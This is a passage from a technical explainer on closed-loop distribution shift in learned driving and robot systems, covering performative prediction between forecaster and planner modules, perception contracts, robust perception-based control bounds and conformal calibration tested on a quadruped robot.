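Take a = c = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 3. If the planner stays frozen, the forecaster's data do not depend on the forecaster, and it fits them perfectly after one retraining. The same holds for the planner if the forecaster stays frozen. The table shows what happens when both teams retrain every round.

| Round | θ, planner frozen | φ, forecaster frozen | θ, both retrain | φ, both retrain |
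|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3.75 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 12.25 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 7.125 | 19 |

Substituting one equation into the other gives θ″ = a + bc + bd·θ, so any distance from the stable pair grows by a factor of bd = 1.5 every two rounds. Each team would report a perfect fit to its latest data throughout.

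Staggering the releases speeds up the divergence, because the factor of 1.5 then applies each time both modules have retrained once. Moving only part of the way to the new fit slows the growth, but can stop it only when the two responses oppose each other. If d were −3, full retraining would still diverge, in widening swings, but moving 30 percent of the way would shrink the distance by about a fifth per round.

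Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) supply the general theory in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*. Their players are competitors, such as navigation apps whose route advice jointly determines travel times, but the mathematics also fits modules in one car. Each player i has its own ratio rᵢ = sᵢβᵢ/γᵢ, where sᵢ measures how strongly that player's data respond to the decisions of all players together. Joint retraining converges to a unique stable combination if

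√(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²) < 1

For the forecaster and planner, the ratios are 0.5 and 3, so the root is about 3.04. The condition is stricter than convergence requires. With d = 1.5, the root is 1.58, still above the limit of 1, but bd is 0.75 and retraining converges. The condition also becomes harder to meet as modules are added, since four modules with a ratio of 0.5 each reach that limit. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) derives confidence intervals for the retrained parameters under nearly the same condition, and the uncertainty in each round includes sampling noise from all earlier rounds.

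### Guarantees for strong responses

When the data respond strongly to the deployed model, finding a stable model is hard in general, whatever the method. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that just past the threshold, the problem is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, even with a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the model.

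*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the obstacle by allowing a random mixture of models produced by a no-regret algorithm. Regret is the total loss of a sequence of models minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, and a no-regret algorithm's average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that picking at random among all the models such an algorithm has produced gives a mixture that is stable up to the average regret. They assume nothing about how the data respond. Each new data point is drawn from the distribution that the current model produces, so the differences between observed and expected losses average out, and only the regret remains.

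Retraining on all past data is a no-regret method for strongly convex losses. In the cyclist example, it produces forecasts of 1, 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.6, which approach one half instead of alternating forever between 1 and 0. That mixture is stable, but it predicts no better than a coin toss. A forecaster that received the car's plan as an input would be right every time.

A stable model can still have a systematic error. Suppose the merge forecast with s = 1.2 must stay between 0 and 10 m. Retraining raises the forecast to 10 m, where it stays, because the others then give way by 13 m and 10 m is the closest allowed forecast. The model is stable, but its forecast is 3 m too low each time. Farina and Perdomo mention worst cases from earlier work in which stable models have the highest loss of all.

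The result extends to several modules if each learns with low regret, however strongly they affect one another. The random choice must then pick a whole set of modules that ran together, not a version of each module separately. The result also extends to stateful environments, where the data depend on every model deployed so far, as when local drivers gradually learn that a robotaxi always yields. In that case, the guarantee is that no fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data that actually occurred. The fleet might still have driven better with a different model, because that model would have produced different data.

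Each round of learning also requires a deployment. For a strongly convex loss, the bound on the remaining instability after T rounds is proportional to (1 + ln T)/T, which is 0.33 for T = 10 and 0.056 for T = 100. A companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), uses methods for solving two-player games to reach stable mixtures with fewer deployments.

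Other work keeps a single model and weakens the feedback instead. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that a suitable penalty on large parameters makes retraining converge despite strong feedback, provided that outcomes respond linearly to the deployed predictions. In the merge example with s = 1.2, adding half the squared forecast to the loss turns the update into θ′ = (1 + 1.2θ)/1.5, which converges to 3.33. The drivers then give way by 5 m, so the forecast is one third too low. The paper also proves that two consecutive updates are enough to calculate the feedback strength. In the same example without a penalty, the forecasts 0, 1 and 2.2 change by 1 and then by 1.2, which gives s = 1.2 and the stable value −5 before the forecasts grow large.

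Fleets also face changes that they did not cause. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) treats the data as a mixture in which a share α comes from an outside source that does not respond to the model and may change over time. The outside share weakens the feedback, so if α is constant, retraining converges for sensitivities up to γ/((1 − α)β). If a quarter of the merge data came from drivers who never give way, the update would be θ′ = 0.75·(1 + 1.2θ), and the forecast would settle at 7.5 m instead of diverging. This forecast would be wrong for both groups, since the responsive drivers would give way by 10 m and the others by 0.

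Feedback also amplifies outside change in this example. If the unresponsive drivers began to give way by 1 m, the stable forecast would rise by 2.5 m, from 7.5 to 10, and retraining would need about 22 rounds to cover 90 percent of the distance. Lee and Zrnic prove in general that the excess loss from retraining grows with the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining on recent data therefore works well when outside conditions change slowly but badly when they fluctuate quickly.

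### Learning from a machine already under control

Control engineers met a related problem decades earlier in system identification, which is fitting a model of a machine to recordings of its inputs and outputs. If a controller is running during the recording, the inputs react to the same disturbances that affect the outputs, and a simple fit can fail to separate the effects of the inputs from those of the disturbances. Lippi cites work on this closed-loop identification bias from as early as 1977.

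The lane car illustrates the bias. At a gain of 0.8, it settles where its steering cancels the wind. The recordings then show a steady correction of 0.1 m per step on a day with light wind and 0.3 m per step on a day with the original wind, while the car's offset stays constant on both days. Fitting a model to these recordings without a wind sensor would give an estimated steering effect of zero, although each meter of correction moves the car by a meter. More data of the same kind would only make this wrong estimate more precise. Adding small random corrections to the steering fixes the problem because they are independent of the wind.

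Lippi divides the trouble with learned controllers into three errors:

- Identification error arises before deployment, when a network learns from data recorded under another controller and absorbs the effects of noise.
- Action error arises when the frozen network goes into service and moves the machine into states unlike its training data.
- Tracking error arises when the network keeps learning in service and its parameters lag behind the best ones, which change as the machine's states change.

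Lippi tested this division on a simulated joint that is unstable without control and whose stiffness becomes noticeable only in large movements. The network learned from 150 samples of small movements and then had to help track large ones. When it was frozen after training, it diverged in 64 of 100 runs. In the other 36, its mean squared tracking error was 0.122, compared with 0.204 for the basic controller alone and 0.0044 for a network that kept learning with limited update sizes. A conventional adaptive controller reached 0.0062 in a separate comparison, so most of the gain came from adapting rather than from the network.

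The 64 percent figure is weak evidence that the network causes shift, because the experimenter also switched the task from small to large movements. That change would have exposed the unlearned stiffness even if the network had never affected the joint. Lippi's theorem on action error also assumes small deviations around a state that a retained controller keeps stable, and the diverging runs left that region.

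Lippi advises keeping the learning slow compared with the machine's motion, so that the joint settles between updates. This protects the fast physical loop but would not help the forecaster and planner, whose responses reinforce each other at any update speed.

### Assumptions that driving modules break

Deep networks do not have strongly convex losses. A strongly convex loss has a single minimum, whereas swapping two hidden neurons together with their connections gives a network different parameters but the same output and loss. Farina and Perdomo's theorem holds for any algorithm with low regret, but the algorithms they list, including gradient descent and retraining on pooled data, have proven regret bounds only for convex losses.

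Perdomo and colleagues and Narang and colleagues both assume that the data respond smoothly to parameter changes. This assumption fails wherever a small change in a module flips a decision. A detector reports a pedestrian only above some confidence level. A planner either enters a gap or waits, and the other driver either brakes or does not. Near such a threshold, a tiny parameter change can shift the data a lot, so no finite s describes the response. Averaging over many drivers with different thresholds can smooth the overall response, but a rare situation may involve too few drivers for that.

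The distribution map D(θ) can include everything that compounds within one drive because, as Perdomo and colleagues point out, a data point can be a whole rollout. The map has no memory, so it leaves out changes between drives, such as road users adapting to the fleet over months.

Therefore, no theorem described above guarantees that retraining a deep driving stack will settle, whether the loop recomputes a safety margin after each change in driving or retrains a whole fleet on its own failures. The threshold examples still suggest a simple warning sign. After each joint retraining, engineers can run the old and new versions of every module on the same fixed inputs and measure how much the outputs changed. Changes that shrink by a steady factor resemble the convergent case, while changes that grow from release to release resemble the forecaster and planner example, even if every module's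 test error is zero.

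## Proofs from perception contracts and the states a controller reaches

Retraining a module responds to a shift that has already happened. When the shift travels through the vehicle's own states, engineers can instead try to prove before deployment that the vehicle never leaves the states in which its perception works. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois has developed such proofs since 2021 under the name perception contracts. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* explains the idea with an imprecise speedometer. A driver who knows the display is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping it 5 below the limit.

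### A region the car cannot leave

Let x be the state of the vehicle, w its surroundings, such as light and fog, and o(x, w) what perception outputs in that state and those surroundings. The controller and the vehicle's physics together turn a state x and a perception output y into the next state f(x, y). A perception contract for a region R of safe states is a map M that assigns a set of outputs M(x) to each state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, require it to meet two conditions:

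- Conformance: for every state x in R and all the surroundings considered, the output o(x, w) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: for every state x in R and every output y in M(x), the next state f(x, y) lies in R again.

For the lane car from the first section, let R be all offsets up to 0.5 m on either side of the center. The detector is exact there, so M(e) needs to contain only e, and the next offset is (1 − k)·e + 0.3. With k = 0.8, every offset in R leads to one between 0.2 and 0.4 m, so the car stays in R, which is therefore an invariant set. With k = 0.5, an offset of 0.5 m leads to 0.55 m, so correctness fails. Choosing a larger region does not fix this, because the car drifts outward from every offset beyond 0.5 m.

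A contract can also allow for errors. With k = 0.8, the following outputs keep the car within half a meter of the center:

| True offset | Lowest safe output | Highest safe output |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 m | −0.875 m | 0.375 m |
| 0 m | −0.25 m | 1 m |
| 0.5 m | 0.375 m | 1.625 m |

At the center, the detector may be wrong by 0.25 m in one direction and by 1 m in the other, because the wind makes up for excess steering. At 0.5 m, it may understate the offset by only 0.125 m. The acceptable error therefore depends on position and direction, which a single accuracy figure for the detector would not show. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) instead defines an estimate as acceptable if the action based on it keeps the system inside its invariant.

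### Why the argument is not circular

The contract has to hold in the states the vehicle reaches, but engineers need the contract to work out which states those are. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) concede in *Refining Perception Contracts* that their central proposition "may seem circular" for this reason.

Induction removes the circularity. The vehicle starts in R, so conformance guarantees that perception's output is in M(x), and correctness then guarantees that the next state is in R. The same two steps apply to every later state. The proof doesn't depend on how the detector behaves outside R. Engineers do have to choose a region first, but it can be larger than the set of states the vehicle reaches. Li and colleagues sample perception over a crude overestimate of the reachable states, then use the contract to prove much tighter limits on where the aircraft goes.

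Changing the controller requires redoing at least part of the proof because the controller is part of f. If engineers lower the lane car's gain from 0.8 to 0.7, offsets in R lead to offsets of at most 0.45 m. They have to repeat the correctness calculation, but the evidence about the detector still covers the region. At a gain of 0.5, no amount of evidence about the detector within 0.5 m would complete the proof. A controller that drives 0.8 m off center to pass parked cars needs a larger region, and therefore evidence from untested states.

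The evidence carries over in full only if the detector satisfies its contract everywhere in R. Suppose it fails in 1 percent of those states, all of them near 0.45 m. A controller that holds the car at 0.375 m would rarely encounter these failures, while one that holds it at 0.45 m would encounter them at almost every step.

### Building a contract from images

Software can prove correctness for every state in a region by calculating on a model of the vehicle. Astorga and colleagues note that conformance cannot be proved formally, because no formal specification determines which images belong to which true position. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 survey by Mitra, Pasareanu and colleagues, also cites the size of the networks and their sensitivity to small changes in the surroundings as obstacles. Researchers therefore prove correctness and test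 conformance on samples.

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) derived a perception contract from what the controller can tolerate. They fitted a simple function to the typical output of a lane-detection network, then used program analysis to find the largest set of outputs around it that kept a simulated car in its lane. This contract is correct by construction, so they only had to measure how often the network stayed inside it. The share exceeded 90 percent in some conditions, but the network matched the contract poorly in parts of the state space, partly because the invariant was too strict.

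Astorga and colleagues give an example of such strictness, a requirement that the car move closer to the center line at every step. When the car is almost on the line, even a very accurate detector sometimes places it on the wrong side, and the car steers away from the line. No realistic detector could meet a contract for that invariant, although the car never comes near the edge of its lane. The researchers solve the problem by applying the requirement only when the car is far enough from the center.

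Li and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting with what perception does. Their algorithm, DaRePC, searches for surroundings in which the system is provably safe:

1. Sample states and surroundings, run perception on each, and fit M so that each set is a ball containing a chosen share of the outputs.
2. Calculate every state that the loop could reach at each time if perception could output anything in M(x).
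3. If all these states meet the safety requirement, stop. The contract is correct.
4. If at some time none of them meets it, stop and return the starting states and surroundings as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, split the set of starting states, discard surroundings in which perception errs badly, and return to step 1.

This discarding narrows the range of surroundings towards a nominal setting, such as clear daylight, in which the system is known to work from at least one starting state. Li and colleagues prove that the search ends with either a contract or a genuine counterexample. Their proof assumes that conformance is full, that the contract shrinks onto perception's actual output as the surroundings narrow, and that the system meets or violates its requirement by some margin.

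### Landing an aircraft and racing a drone

The first case study is a simulated aircraft that approaches a runway from 2.3 km away, using a neural network to find key points of the runway in camera images. The surroundings vary in ambient light and sun angle. Li and colleagues aimed for a contract that contains 90 percent of perception's outputs. By their formula, 99.9 percent confidence in this required about 34,000 samples with 91 percent of them inside the contract, and they used 40,000.

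After 12 rounds of refinement, 92.4 percent of the samples met the contract, and the calculated approach stayed within the required corridor. All 30 simulated landings in the surroundings that remained were safe, while 8 of 10 in the discarded surroundings were unsafe. The map of safe surroundings was irregular. Low sun made the runway too bright for the network in good ambient light but compensated for dim ambient light. With a wider range of starting heights, 100 to 140 m instead of 118 to 122 m, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from the states it identified violated the requirement.

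The other study simulates a drone flying through a series of gates in fog and poor light. Because the drone's perception is so sensitive, Li and colleagues set the target at 70 percent, and they reached 72.4 percent. All 20 flights in the accepted surroundings were safe, while 19 of the 20 flights outside them were unsafe.

The theorem assumes that every output lies in the contract, but in the 30 safe simulated landings about 1.4 percent of outputs, or around 14 per landing, did not. One landing also left the calculated set of reachable states, though it still met the requirement. The system evidently tolerates some misses, but only the simulations show this, and if one landing in ten were unsafe, a run of 30 safe ones would still occur about 4 percent of the time. The statistical bound on conformance is also weaker than it looks, because it applies to a contract fixed in advance, and the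 algorithm fits the contract to the same samples it then uses to measure conformance.

Li and colleagues limit the method to cases where deployment produces the same distribution of states and surroundings as the sampling did. A controller could break this condition in the drone example, because the drone's perception combines the current image with earlier ones, so its accuracy depends on how the drone has been moving, especially on sharp turns. The researchers therefore sampled along the planned path. A new planner with sharper turns would change the perception errors even if the drone passed through the same positions.

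*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a later version, proves that the aircraft converges to a small region around its planned path, instead of only staying within limits. The proof shows that a measure of the distance from the path keeps falling for every output the contract allows. The study added satellite-based images of Heathrow and O'Hare to the rendered ones. It still estimates conformance from samples drawn from a distribution that the user chooses.

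### Reading the contract backwards

A contract gives the possible outputs for a known true state, but a vehicle in operation has the output and must estimate the state. An inverse perception contract takes the output and gives a set that should contain the true state. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a small network to produce such sets for a real quadcopter that had to land on a pad. If the set fit within the landing tolerance of 10 × 10 × 5 cm, the quadcopter landed at the set's center. If not, it moved closer and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 trials. The same procedure with a tiny fixed set, which amounts to trusting each measurement, failed in 9 of 10 trials.

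The set did not contain the true position in 0.19 percent of test measurements. When the researchers raised the camera software's buffer size from 1 to 5, so that images arrived later, the figure rose to 11.05 percent. The program that locates the pad and the network that produces the sets did not change. This is the third route from the first section, an update to a neighboring part of the system.

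Miao and colleagues use inverse sets to correct perception while the vehicle drives. From all the states that fit the current output, their method picks the riskiest one that still lies in R, and the controller acts as if the vehicle were in that state. They prove that the corrected system stays in R if the inverse set always contains the true state and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

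This would stop the lane car with k = 0.5 from drifting out of its lane, but the steering would be jerky. If R now extends to 0.9 m, where the car touches the lane line, an output of 0.5 m fits every offset from 0.5 to 0.9 m, so the controller steers for 0.9 m. The correction of 0.45 m exceeds the push of 0.3 m, and the car moves back by 0.15 m. Starting from the center, its successive offsets are 0.3, 0.45, 0.525, 0.375, 0.488 and 0.544 m, and it never passes 0.55 m. However, engineers have to know that the output can be 0.5 m when the offset is 0.9 m, and the human recordings don't show this because they end at 0.5 m.

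Miao and colleagues tested the method on simulated cars that kept their lane and followed another vehicle, using three road shapes, six weather conditions and three controllers. With true values from the simulator, all 54 combinations were safe. With learned perception, only the 9 in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened trips by 2.8 percent on average. The researchers trace the 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state lay outside the inverse set.

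Those failures were unevenly spread across controllers. With the same perception and the same inverse contract, the correction fixed 15 of 15 unsafe cases for one steering method, 12 of 15 for another and 6 of 15 for the third. The data for that contract came from three hours of driving with "a safe controller". Closed-loop distribution shift would produce this pattern if some controllers took the car into states that were rare in those three hours. But the study did not check which states each controller reached, and the three may also differ in how much error they can tolerate.

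| Test | Samples that met the contract | Safe closed-loop runs |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, simulated landing | 92.4% | 30 of 30 |
| Li and colleagues, simulated drone race | 72.4% | 20 of 20 |
| Sun and colleagues, real quadcopter | 99.8% | 10 of 10 |
| Miao and colleagues, simulated driving | 91.2% | 42 of 54 |

The system with the lowest share of conforming samples had no failures. The tests differed in difficulty. The drone flew only in surroundings that the algorithm had accepted, while the cars drove in weather that the researchers chose because it breaks perception. The share also counts all misses equally, although a miss endangers the vehicle only if the output is also outside what the loop tolerates. Other methods give a probability that an error bound holds over all states at once. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues,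 2024) describes these methods as checking a chosen fraction of a system's behaviors instead of all of them.

### Errors that grow away from the training data

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, had already broken the same circle with a different tool. They assume a linear system with known dynamics and a perception error that grows with distance from the nearest training example. Let d be the vehicle's largest distance from the training data, ε₀ the largest error on those data, and S the rate at which the error grows. Let D be the value d would have under perfect perception, and G the loop's amplification of perception errors. Then

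perception error ≤ ε₀ + S·d

d ≤ D + G·(perception error)

Each line needs the other. Perception is accurate if the vehicle stays close to the data, and the vehicle stays close if perception is accurate. Substituting the first into the second gives

d ≤ (D + G·ε₀)/(1 − G·S)

The bound holds if G·S is below 1 and the result is no larger than r, the distance up to which the growth rate S applies. If S is 0, this is the condition from the first section, where the perception error has a fixed limit.

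Suppose engineers trained the lane car's detector only at the center of the lane, where it is exact, and its error grows by up to 0.2 m per meter of offset within 0.5 m. G is 1 for both gains. With k = 0.8, D is 0.375 m and the bound is 0.375/(1 − 0.2) = 0.47 m, so the car provably stays where the error estimate applies. With k = 0.5, D is 0.6 m and the bound is 0.75 m, so the proof fails. If S were 1 or more, there would be no bound, because a detector with that much error could output zero everywhere.

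Dean and colleagues use the condition to design the controller, but a controller that reacts less to perception errors also follows its path less closely. The system's dynamics limit how far engineers can improve both. For one class of systems, they prove that the condition is necessary. In these systems, if the designer allows a larger G, some error function with growth rate S makes the loop unstable.

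They tested the approach on images of a moving circle and on dashboard-camera images from a driving simulator. Both tests used simplified linear dynamics. Standard controllers, which treated perception as an ordinary noisy sensor, drove the system away from the training data until perception failed. The robust controllers kept it close to that data over 200 rollouts, even with a map-matching method that may violate the smoothness assumption.

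The procedure estimates S by sampling many points around each training example, taking the steepest observed growth in error, and adding a margin. The number of points does not depend on image size, but it grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the procedure is manageable for a position and a speed but impractical for a whole traffic scene. In 2026, *VISION-SLS* still described model-based guarantees for control from images as mainly limited to linear, low-dimensional systems, or dependent on designing estimation and control separately.

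Dean and colleagues end by warning that when engineers use data collected under one controller to build another, the distribution of observations shifts, and any statistical bound on performance has to account for that shift. Their own bound avoids this problem because it depends on the distance from the training data, not on how often each state occurs. A controller that satisfies the condition stays within the region covered by the error bound, whichever controller gathered the data. However, the guarantee relies on a worst-case assumption about the error throughout that region, which samples can support but not prove.

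### Can verified parts make an unsafe whole?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to assuring systems part by part. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes the central claim of her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012): "Safety is a system property, not a component property". In the trade magazine *Control*, she says that accidents increasingly happen even though nothing failed, because of problems in the design and in how components interact. More reliable components would not prevent such accidents.

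The lane car with k = 0.5 is an example of this type of accident, because its detector and controller would each pass a separate test. An invariance proof would fail for the combination, because the correctness condition includes the controller and the vehicle's physics. The contract specifies one module, but it is derived from the safety of the whole loop, so changing the controller can change what the detector must do. Leveson similarly recommends in *System safety* (2018) that engineers treat safety as a control problem, in which the system enforces limits on its own behavior, instead of a reliability problem.

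The proof answers her objection only for the interactions included in the model. For the lane car with k = 0.8, it covers every sequence of gusts up to 0.3 m per step, including those nobody has imagined. A gust of 0.45 m can take the car from 0.5 to 0.55 m, outside R, even though the detector and the controller are unchanged. Astorga and colleagues make this dependence explicit by requiring, in their theorem, a model of the environment that can reproduce everything the real environment does.

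Other vehicles are the hardest part of that requirement. Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s, and the follower's safety proof assumes that no car brakes harder than 6 m/s². If both brake at that rate and reaction time is ignored, a gap of 5 m is enough. An update then lets the front car brake at 9 m/s². It now stops in 22 m while the follower needs 33 m, so they collide. The update may have made the front car safer according to its own proof. The follower's proof contains no mathematical error, but its assumption about braking is now false.

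Engineers can reduce this exposure without predicting every scenario. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026) argues that thorough hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of accidents, for example through monitoring and interlocks that automatically block unsafe actions. In the lane car, a wind sensor could trigger a stop before the push exceeds the 0.3 m that the proof assumes. This helps if a known assumption fails, but it doesn't protect against an influence that nobody included. Leveson also counts the organization around the machine as part of the system. Whether anyone repeats the correctness calculation after a controller update depends on company procedure, which models of the vehicle's dynamics don't include.

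## Robot experiments on calibrating perception when the planner changes

Conformal prediction needs only data, whereas the proofs behind perception contracts need a model of the vehicle and its controller. It turns a module's errors on held-out data into an error bound that holds with a chosen probability, for any module and any error distribution. Dixit and colleagues used a four-legged robot to test whether such a bound can still hold when the planner responds to it.

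### A bound from ranked errors

Suppose an obstacle detector draws a box around a chair, and the box is sometimes too small. Engineers run the detector in nine rooms and measure how far the box would have to grow on every side to enclose the chair. In centimeters and in order of size, the nine scores are

2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 14, 30

The engineers want at least an 80 percent chance that the inflation will be enough in a tenth room. If that room comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked. It therefore has an 80 percent chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case it cannot exceed the eighth-smallest of the nine measured scores. The engineers therefore add that score, 14 cm, to every box.

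*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the general rule. With n scores and an accepted failure rate α, the bound is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. At 95 percent, nine scores give a rank of 10, which is more than the number of scores, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound at that level requires at least 19 rooms. A poor detector makes the bound larger but does not invalidate it.

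The argument requires the ten scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

The 80 percent is also an average over many repetitions, each with nine new rooms. Engineers calibrate once, and their rooms may happen to be easy, so Dixit and colleagues use a stricter rule that gives 99 percent confidence that their one set of rooms yields a good enough bound. With 400 rooms and a target of 85 percent, this rule raises the rank from 341 to 357.

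### One score per room

Suppose the nine scores came from the robot's usual paths. Adding 14 cm to every box closes some gaps between chairs on the planner's map, so the robot walks around the chairs instead of between them. This is the closed-loop distribution shift described in the first section. Scores from the new paths are not exchangeable with the old ones, so the 80 percent guarantee no longer applies. Recalibrating on the new paths would change the inflation, which would change the paths again.

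Statisticians can correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the inputs in use. According to *KMM-CP* (2026), for this correction engineers must know how much more often each input occurs in use than in calibration, and the calibration data must cover every input that can occur. The robot's engineers cannot know these relative frequencies in advance, because the robot's paths depend on the inflation they are trying to calculate. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) defines the same problem for laboratory work, where a model fitted to measured molecules proposes the next molecules to test.

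Dixit and colleagues avoid having to predict the paths. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Collect rooms in which the true positions of all obstacles are known.
2. In each room, run the detector from every state in a fixed set of robot positions and velocities. The room's score is the smallest inflation that makes the boxes enclose every visible obstacle from all of these states.
3. Apply the quantile rule to the rooms' scores.
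4. In use, enlarge every box by the resulting amount.
5. Treat a place as occupied only if the enlarged boxes have covered it in every view so far.
6. Let the planner move only through space that the robot has seen to be free.

The table applies step 2 to the nine rooms, with invented values for the worst viewpoint.

| Room | Inflation needed on the usual path | Inflation needed from the worst viewpoint |
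|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 cm | 25 cm |
| 2 | 3 cm | 12 cm |
| 3 | 4 cm | 40 cm |
| 4 | 5 cm | 18 cm |
| 5 | 6 cm | 55 cm |
| 6 | 8 cm | 20 cm |
| 7 | 9 cm | 35 cm |
| 8 | 14 cm | 70 cm |
| 9 | 30 cm | 60 cm |

The eighth-smallest score is now 60 cm instead of 14 cm. Room 2 is the only room where an inflation of 14 cm would have been enough from every viewpoint.

If a new room's score is at most 60 cm, the enlarged boxes enclose its visible obstacles from every state in the set, and therefore along any path through those states. The score does not depend on the planner, so engineers can replace the planner without recalibrating, whereas a perception contract requires a new correctness proof when the controller changes. A new detector still requires recalibration.

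Step 5 removes much of the excess size. Suppose a chair occupies the stretch from 2.0 to 2.5 m along a wall. From one viewpoint the enlarged box covers 1.3 to 2.9 m, and from another it covers 1.8 to 3.2 m. If both boxes contain the chair, the chair must lie between 1.8 and 2.9 m. But if a single box leaves out part of the chair, the robot marks that part as free, and no later view restores it. The guarantee therefore has to cover all the views in a room at once.

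### Simulated rooms and a real robot

The robot was a Unitree Go1 with a depth camera that has a 70-degree field of view and a range of 1 to 5 m. Its detector, 3DETR, is a pretrained network that outputs three-dimensional boxes. For calibration, Dixit and colleagues simulated 400 rooms of 8 × 8 m, each with one to five chairs modeled on real furniture, and ran the detector from 2,000 sampled states. They set the target at 85 percent.

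They compared their method with a baseline that also uses conformal prediction but limits the miss rate averaged over all rooms and viewpoints. On the real robot, their worst-viewpoint method enlarged each box by 0.73 m and the averaged baseline by 0.02 m. In simulation, the enlargements were 0.75 m and 0.05 m. Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025) added faster trials in an extended version of the study, which the *International Journal of Robotics Research* published online in November 2025.

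In the table, a misdetection is a trial in which the robot marked part of a chair as free at any time.

| Test | Collisions, worst viewpoint | Collisions, averaged | Misdetections, worst viewpoint | Misdetections, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 simulated rooms | 0% | 14% | 0% | 54% |
| 30 real layouts at 0.4 m/s | 10% | 50% | 7% | 100% |
| 15 real layouts at 1.5 m/s | 20% | 67% | not measured | not measured |

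In simulation, the averaged baseline stayed just within the 15 percent collision limit, although it misdetected chairs in more than half of the rooms. A chair wrongly marked as free space causes no collision if the robot never goes there. In another set of simulated runs in the same study, the baseline avoided collisions in 95 to 99 percent of rooms, so its collision rate in simulation is uncertain. The baseline missed the safety target when the researchers placed a single chair directly between the start and the goal.

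The difference on the real robot is much clearer, with 3 collisions in 30 layouts compared with 15. It is less certain that the method met its 85 percent target, because a robot with a true safety rate of 80 percent would do at least this well in about one of every eight such experiments. The formal guarantee also does not strictly apply to these trials, because the real rooms contained four to eight chairs of types that the calibration had not included. Dixit and colleagues relied on depth measurements to keep simulation and reality similar. Misdetections occurred in 7 percent of trials, or 2 of 30, so at least one of the three collisions must have had a cause other than an undersized box.

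At 1.5 m/s, the worst-viewpoint method collided in 3 of 15 layouts, above the 15 percent limit. A robot with a true collision rate of exactly 15 percent would collide in at least 3 of 15 layouts about 40 percent of the time. Mei and colleagues argue that the calibration still holds at the higher speed because they kept the sampled positions and scaled up only the velocities. But the calibration covers the detector's errors, and the guarantee also depends on a planner that can keep the moving robot inside the space it knows to be free.

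The comparison does not isolate the effect of the planner. The averaged baseline allows misses in 15 percent of single views. If a trial contained 20 independent views, 96 percent of trials would have at least one miss, even if the robot visited exactly the viewpoints used for calibration. Successive views of a chair are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but step 5 makes each of those misses permanent. A better control would score the worst view on each recorded path and then let the planner respond to the resulting inflation. Without such a control, the study supports calibrating for whole trips more strongly than it supports covering every possible trip.

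### A planner that hurries towards the goal

Another simulation comes closer to isolating the shift. The planner normally gives equal weight to the distance traveled and the distance still to go. The researchers multiplied the weight on the remaining distance by ten and ran both methods again without recalibrating.

They measured the shift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of states the robot visited and the distribution of states sampled for calibration. This divergence is zero if the two distributions match and grows as they differ more.

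| Method | Weight on remaining distance | Divergence | Misdetections | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 1 | 2.09 | 54% | 14% |
| Averaged | 10 | 2.72 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst viewpoint | 1 | 1.48 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst viewpoint | 10 | 2.04 | 2% | 0% |

Misdetections under the averaged baseline rose by ten points as the shift grew, as the theory predicts, but with 100 rooms per setting, a rise of that size could be due to chance. Mei and colleagues write that larger shifts lead to more collisions for this baseline, yet its collision rate fell from 14 to 2 percent. The worst-viewpoint method stayed far below its limit in both settings with a single inflation value, which is its main claimed practical advantage.

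### What the worst viewpoint costs

Inflating the boxes by 0.73 m on each side narrows a 1.8 m gap to roughly 0.4 m. When the researchers rotated the simulated chairs, boxes aligned with the walls fitted them badly, and the necessary inflation rose to 1.10 m. The robot then often got stuck because its map showed no way through.

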